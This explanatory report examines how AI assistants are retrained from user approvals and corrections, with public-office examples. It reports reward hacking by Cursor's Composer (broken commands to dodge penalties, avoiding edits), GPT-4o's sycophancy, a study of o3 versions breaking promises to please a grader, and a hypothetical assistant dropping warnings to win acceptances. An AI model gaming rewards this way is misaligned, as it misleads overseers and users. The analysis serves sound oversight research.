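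The training method needs fresh data from the version of the model being trained. Cursor therefore releases a version, collects programmers' responses to its suggestions, adjusts the weights and releases the next version. Each cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Cursor's Tab model handles over 400 million requests a day, far more than any public office could supply.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, with an acceptance rate 28% higher. If the old model showed 1,000 suggestions and programmers accepted 300, for example, the new one would show 790 and they would accept about 303. This is an improvement, because programmers would see about 30% fewer unwanted suggestions while accepting almost the same number. Jackson and colleagues do not report whether the accepted code was more often correct.

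What an assistant learns depends heavily on what counts as a rejection. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source system that learns from users' responses to its suggestions. It records a rejection if the user makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. This rule may suit a line of code, but under it a caseworker who spent 30 seconds checking a date against a letter before accepting it would count as rejecting it. The model would learn more from a less careful colleague who accepted the date at a glance, because that would count as approval.

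Cursor now uses a similar method for Composer, a model that can read files, run commands and edit code. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can release a new version every five hours, after testing it for significant regressions. In a comparison with real users, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These measures are better than a key press because the user has had time to discover a mistake. A benefits office could similarly check whether anyone had to correct a letter after sending it.

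### Corrected fields and edited text

Retraining on corrected labels is the mechanism closest to the housing caseworker's corrected date. *Learning from Accountants* (2026), a blog post whose author works with the software company PredictAP, describes its use for invoices. A model proposes codes for supplier, property and account, and sends invoices to a reviewer when its confidence is low. The accountant approves or changes each field. A change shows the model was wrong and supplies a better answer. PredictAP retrains its models on these corrections every day.

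The post suggests the system could also ask why a prediction was wrong, or learn from weaker signals such as how long an accountant spends on a field. The post gives no figures for accuracy or time saved.

An account code is usually right or wrong, but people can edit a letter in many acceptable ways. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, compare several ways to train a model on edited text:

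- Treat the final text as the correct answer and train the model to produce it.
- Treat the final text as better than the draft and train the model to prefer it.
- Treat the amount of editing as a cost and train the model to reduce it.

If a caseworker corrects the date in a draft but leaves a clumsy paragraph alone, a model trained on the final text also learns to write clumsy paragraphs. If it is trained on a comparison of the two versions, it learns only that the edited one is better. Scoring drafts by the amount of editing has a different weakness, because correcting one digit in a date adds less to the score than rewriting a harmless greeting. An unedited draft gets the best score, zero, whether or not anyone read it.

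Misra and colleagues prove that the methods have different strengths, depending on the users and the data. In tests with simulated users, a combination did better than any single method. Their proofs assume that people tend to edit towards better text. For example, if an ideal model would write version B four times as often as version A, people must change A to B four times as often as they change B to A. That assumption fails if caseworkers routinely delete appeal information to make letters shorter.

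### How fast a tool should learn

*Learning from Accountants* warns that a tool that learns too fast may copy an outlier, such as an accountant's mistake, while one that learns too slowly makes people fix the same error repeatedly.

Suppose 5% of accountants' corrections are wrong. If the tool changes how it codes a supplier after a single correction, one change in 20 introduces an error that appears on every later invoice from that supplier until someone notices. If the tool waits until two accountants have made the same correction, the chance that both are wrong falls to 1 in 400 or less, if their mistakes are independent. If it waits for 20 corrections, staff must fix the same error 20 times, which might take a day for a busy supplier but more than a year and a half for one that bills monthly.

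An office can let the assistant adopt some changes faster than others. If a caseworker prefers short sentences, the assistant could apply that preference to her own drafts at once, because a mistake would do little harm and she could easily reverse it. A new rule about which date a benefit runs from would affect other people's cases, so someone who knows the law should approve it first. That person could approve it after a single correction if the correction was clearly right. If nobody has time to examine each correction, the office can wait for more corrections instead of relying on expert review.

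### When a better model makes new mistakes

Frequent updates have another drawback. Officers learn from experience where a tool tends to fail, and an update can make that knowledge wrong. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, give the example of a doctor whose software is 95% accurate at predicting which patients will return to hospital. After a year, she has learned that she can trust it for elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients.

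The researchers tested this idea in an online game. Workers judged 150 objects with advice from an AI that was right 80% of the time. When they didn't trust the advice, they could work out the answer another way, at a cost. Halfway through, the AI's accuracy rose to 85%. Workers' results improved if the update introduced no new kinds of error. If it introduced new kinds, they scored lower than workers whose AI had not improved, because they had to relearn when to trust it.

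Bansal and colleagues measure this with a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version got right

Suppose the old version gets 900 of 1,000 letters right and the new one gets 930 right, including 855 of those 900. The new version's compatibility with the old one is 855 ÷ 900, or 95%. The update fixed 75 errors but introduced 45 in letters that officers may have stopped checking.

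Ordinary retraining can make a model more accurate overall but wrong on many cases it used to get right. In one study, researchers trained a simple model to predict hospital deaths from 200 examples, then trained a more accurate one on 5,000. The new model kept only 40% of the old one's correct predictions. Developers can add a penalty during training for errors the old model did not make. In the researchers' tests, this often preserved more of the old model's correct predictions with little loss of accuracy, although preserving a very high share reduced accuracy more.

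Updating a language model can also make it fail on cases the older version got right. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), replacing Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 lost 6.7% of the older model's correct judgements about whether a document was relevant to a search. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for warning signs of such losses in small models that anyone can download. In one of their examples, the old model correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, and the new one chose the howler monkey. The most useful warning sign depended on the task. Sheng and Lu suggest sending risky cases back to the old model, but have tested this only as a proof of concept.

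The method also needs access to the model's internal calculations, which commercial providers usually don't allow. An authority using the planning tool, which relies on outside models, would need a simpler check. Before each update, the tool's supplier could run the old and new versions on the same few hundred old documents and tell officers which kinds of error were new. This would be practical with a few updates a year, but not with one every two hours.

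### When approval becomes the target

Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to earn approval without doing better work. Cursor saw this twice while training its Composer model. At first, Cursor discarded training examples in which the model issued an invalid command. The model learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which spared it a negative reward. It also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. Jackson and colleagues noticed the drop in edits and changed the reward. They point out that such tricks are easier to detect with real users, who need their work done, than in a simulation.

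A better-known failure occurred in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

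Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour seemed slightly off. But its standard tests looked good and users in a small trial liked it, so the company released it. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after completing the release. It wrote in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It has since said that it will block a release over concerns about a model's behaviour even when user trials look good.

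OpenAI did not measure how much the ratings contributed. It had changed several things at once, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, so the ratings probably contributed but have not been shown to be the only cause.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is an automated process that scores the model's outputs. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model can look exactly like one that follows its developers' intentions.

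To separate the two, the researchers trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and in the other set these preferences were swapped. The researchers then gave both copies a programming task in which they could keep a promise to a supervisor or break it to finish the work. They repeated this with an earlier and a later version from one training run of OpenAI's o3.

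| Promises broken | Grader said to reward completion | Grader said to reward honesty | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Later version | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The later version was far more sensitive to what it believed the grader wanted. It had broken its promises at close to the 87% rate before reading the documents, so the main effect came from learning that the grader valued honesty. Across 14 coding tests, later versions also sided with the grader more often on average, though the trend varied between tests. None of these versions had received safety training, and the results don't describe the o3 model that OpenAI released.

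Neither case involved officials. ChatGPT's users rated how much they liked a reply, while an officer approves a document she is responsible for. Højmark and colleagues studied automated graders and beliefs they planted. Their result makes it plausible that a model trained on officers' approvals could learn to track those approvals, but it doesn't show that this happens.

A simpler version of the problem could still arise with a model that does not reason about its grader. Suppose an assistant handles 100 letters that each contain two dates. It can insert its best guess with or without a warning to the caseworker to check it. The guess is wrong in 30 letters. Caseworkers catch all 30 errors with a warning but only ten without one, which is about the rate that Beck and colleagues found for errors that required understanding the rules.

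| | Accepted unchanged | Wrong dates sent out |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 90 | 20 |
| Warning | 70 | 0 |

An assistant rewarded for accepted suggestions would learn to leave out the warning. Rewarding it for dates later found to be correct would avoid this, but someone would have to check them.

### Earned autonomy in the Digital Apprentice

Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, propose a way to control how much a learning assistant may do alone. The assistant has a separate level of autonomy for each skill. It begins by observing, then writes drafts that a person reviews in full, then proposes outputs for approval, and finally acts independently unless an exception arises. A quality score, where one is available, must also be high enough for promotion. The other conditions are:

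- People corrected a smaller share of outputs than they did three review periods earlier.
- The share they corrected is below a fixed limit.
- A person has explicitly authorised the promotion, and the system has recorded it.

The system automatically reduces the assistant's autonomy, without needing authorisation, if people correct too many of its outputs or if new requests differ too much from earlier ones.

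Suppose the limit is 5%, and a caseworker corrects 12, 9, 7 and 4 of every 100 letters in four successive periods. The assistant meets both conditions on corrections. But the figures would be the same if the assistant made errors in 12 of every 100 letters throughout and the caseworker caught fewer each time. To guard against this, Weber and Taneja recommend occasionally planting errors to check the reviewer. They do not require the reviewer to pass such a check before the assistant is promoted, and adding that requirement would be a simple improvement.

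The required authorisation covers what the assistant may do but not what it learns. Corrections go into its memory at once and affect later outputs within hours. When enough have accumulated, the system can use them to retrain the model, and an automatic quality score can block a bad update. The proposal leaves the threshold for retraining to future work and doesn't require a person to approve each update.

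The assistant also learns from an automatic scorer, which ranks several candidate drafts before a person sees the best one. In the pilot, each rejected draft produced a training comparison with a weight of 0.35, while a person's correction had a weight of 1. With four candidates, the three rejected drafts would have a combined weight of 1.05, slightly more than the person's correction.

The memory is fully reversible, because deleting a note leaves the model unchanged. Retraining is harder to undo. Weber and Taneja want every update to be traceable to a particular correction or decision, which would help staff find a bad label. But staff would still have to restore an earlier model or retrain without the label to remove its effect.

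Weber and Taneja, who work for the company Pheo, measured only the quality of the text. They ran 40 to 60 prompts under each condition and had another AI model score the outputs. The average score rose from 0.717 to 0.957 after the assistant learned a professional's methods. When the topics changed, it fell to 0.930, and a different way of generating answers restored it to 0.957. They report no confidence intervals, and the scores are for outputs that no person had yet reviewed. The pilot did not test whether promotion, demotion and authorisation prevent bad decisions.

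### Approval requests and lasting permission

Mitchell and colleagues warn that repeated approvals tire reviewers and that relying on agents weakens the skills needed to oversee them. They suggest that reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's, assess related actions together, take breaks and regularly do the work without the agent. Reviewers should not benefit from approving an output. Developers should also check approvals against an independent measure of review quality before training on them.

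The position paper draws on other people's studies and doesn't test these remedies together. It concentrates on preventing poor approvals and offers little on how to undo their effect on a model's training. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a person judges a search result after it appears, but has to authorise an agent's actions while a complex plan is under way. They also accept that measuring reviewers' attention is a form of workplace surveillance, which managers could misuse to judge performance.

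Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask users by default to approve many of its actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

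Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands, and the company used these results to justify making that check the default. Anthropic has an interest in the conclusion, and the testers worked in an artificial environment where a mistake could not damage their own projects. Still, the fall during long sessions supports the argument about fatigue. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of requests for single actions. They may pay more attention to plans, or plans may contain more to disagree with.

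The same people can also grant lasting permission. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had either turned off the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a type of command. Someone tired of interruptions can prevent many later requests with one click. An office could avoid this by having officers approve drafts separately from anything the assistant will remember.

In the housing office, the caseworker could let the assistant remember her plain sentences for her own letters. A proposed rule to leave out appeal information would go to the person responsible for the standard letters, along with the edit that prompted it. That person could see that the tenant had already appealed and reject the rule before it affected anyone else's letters.
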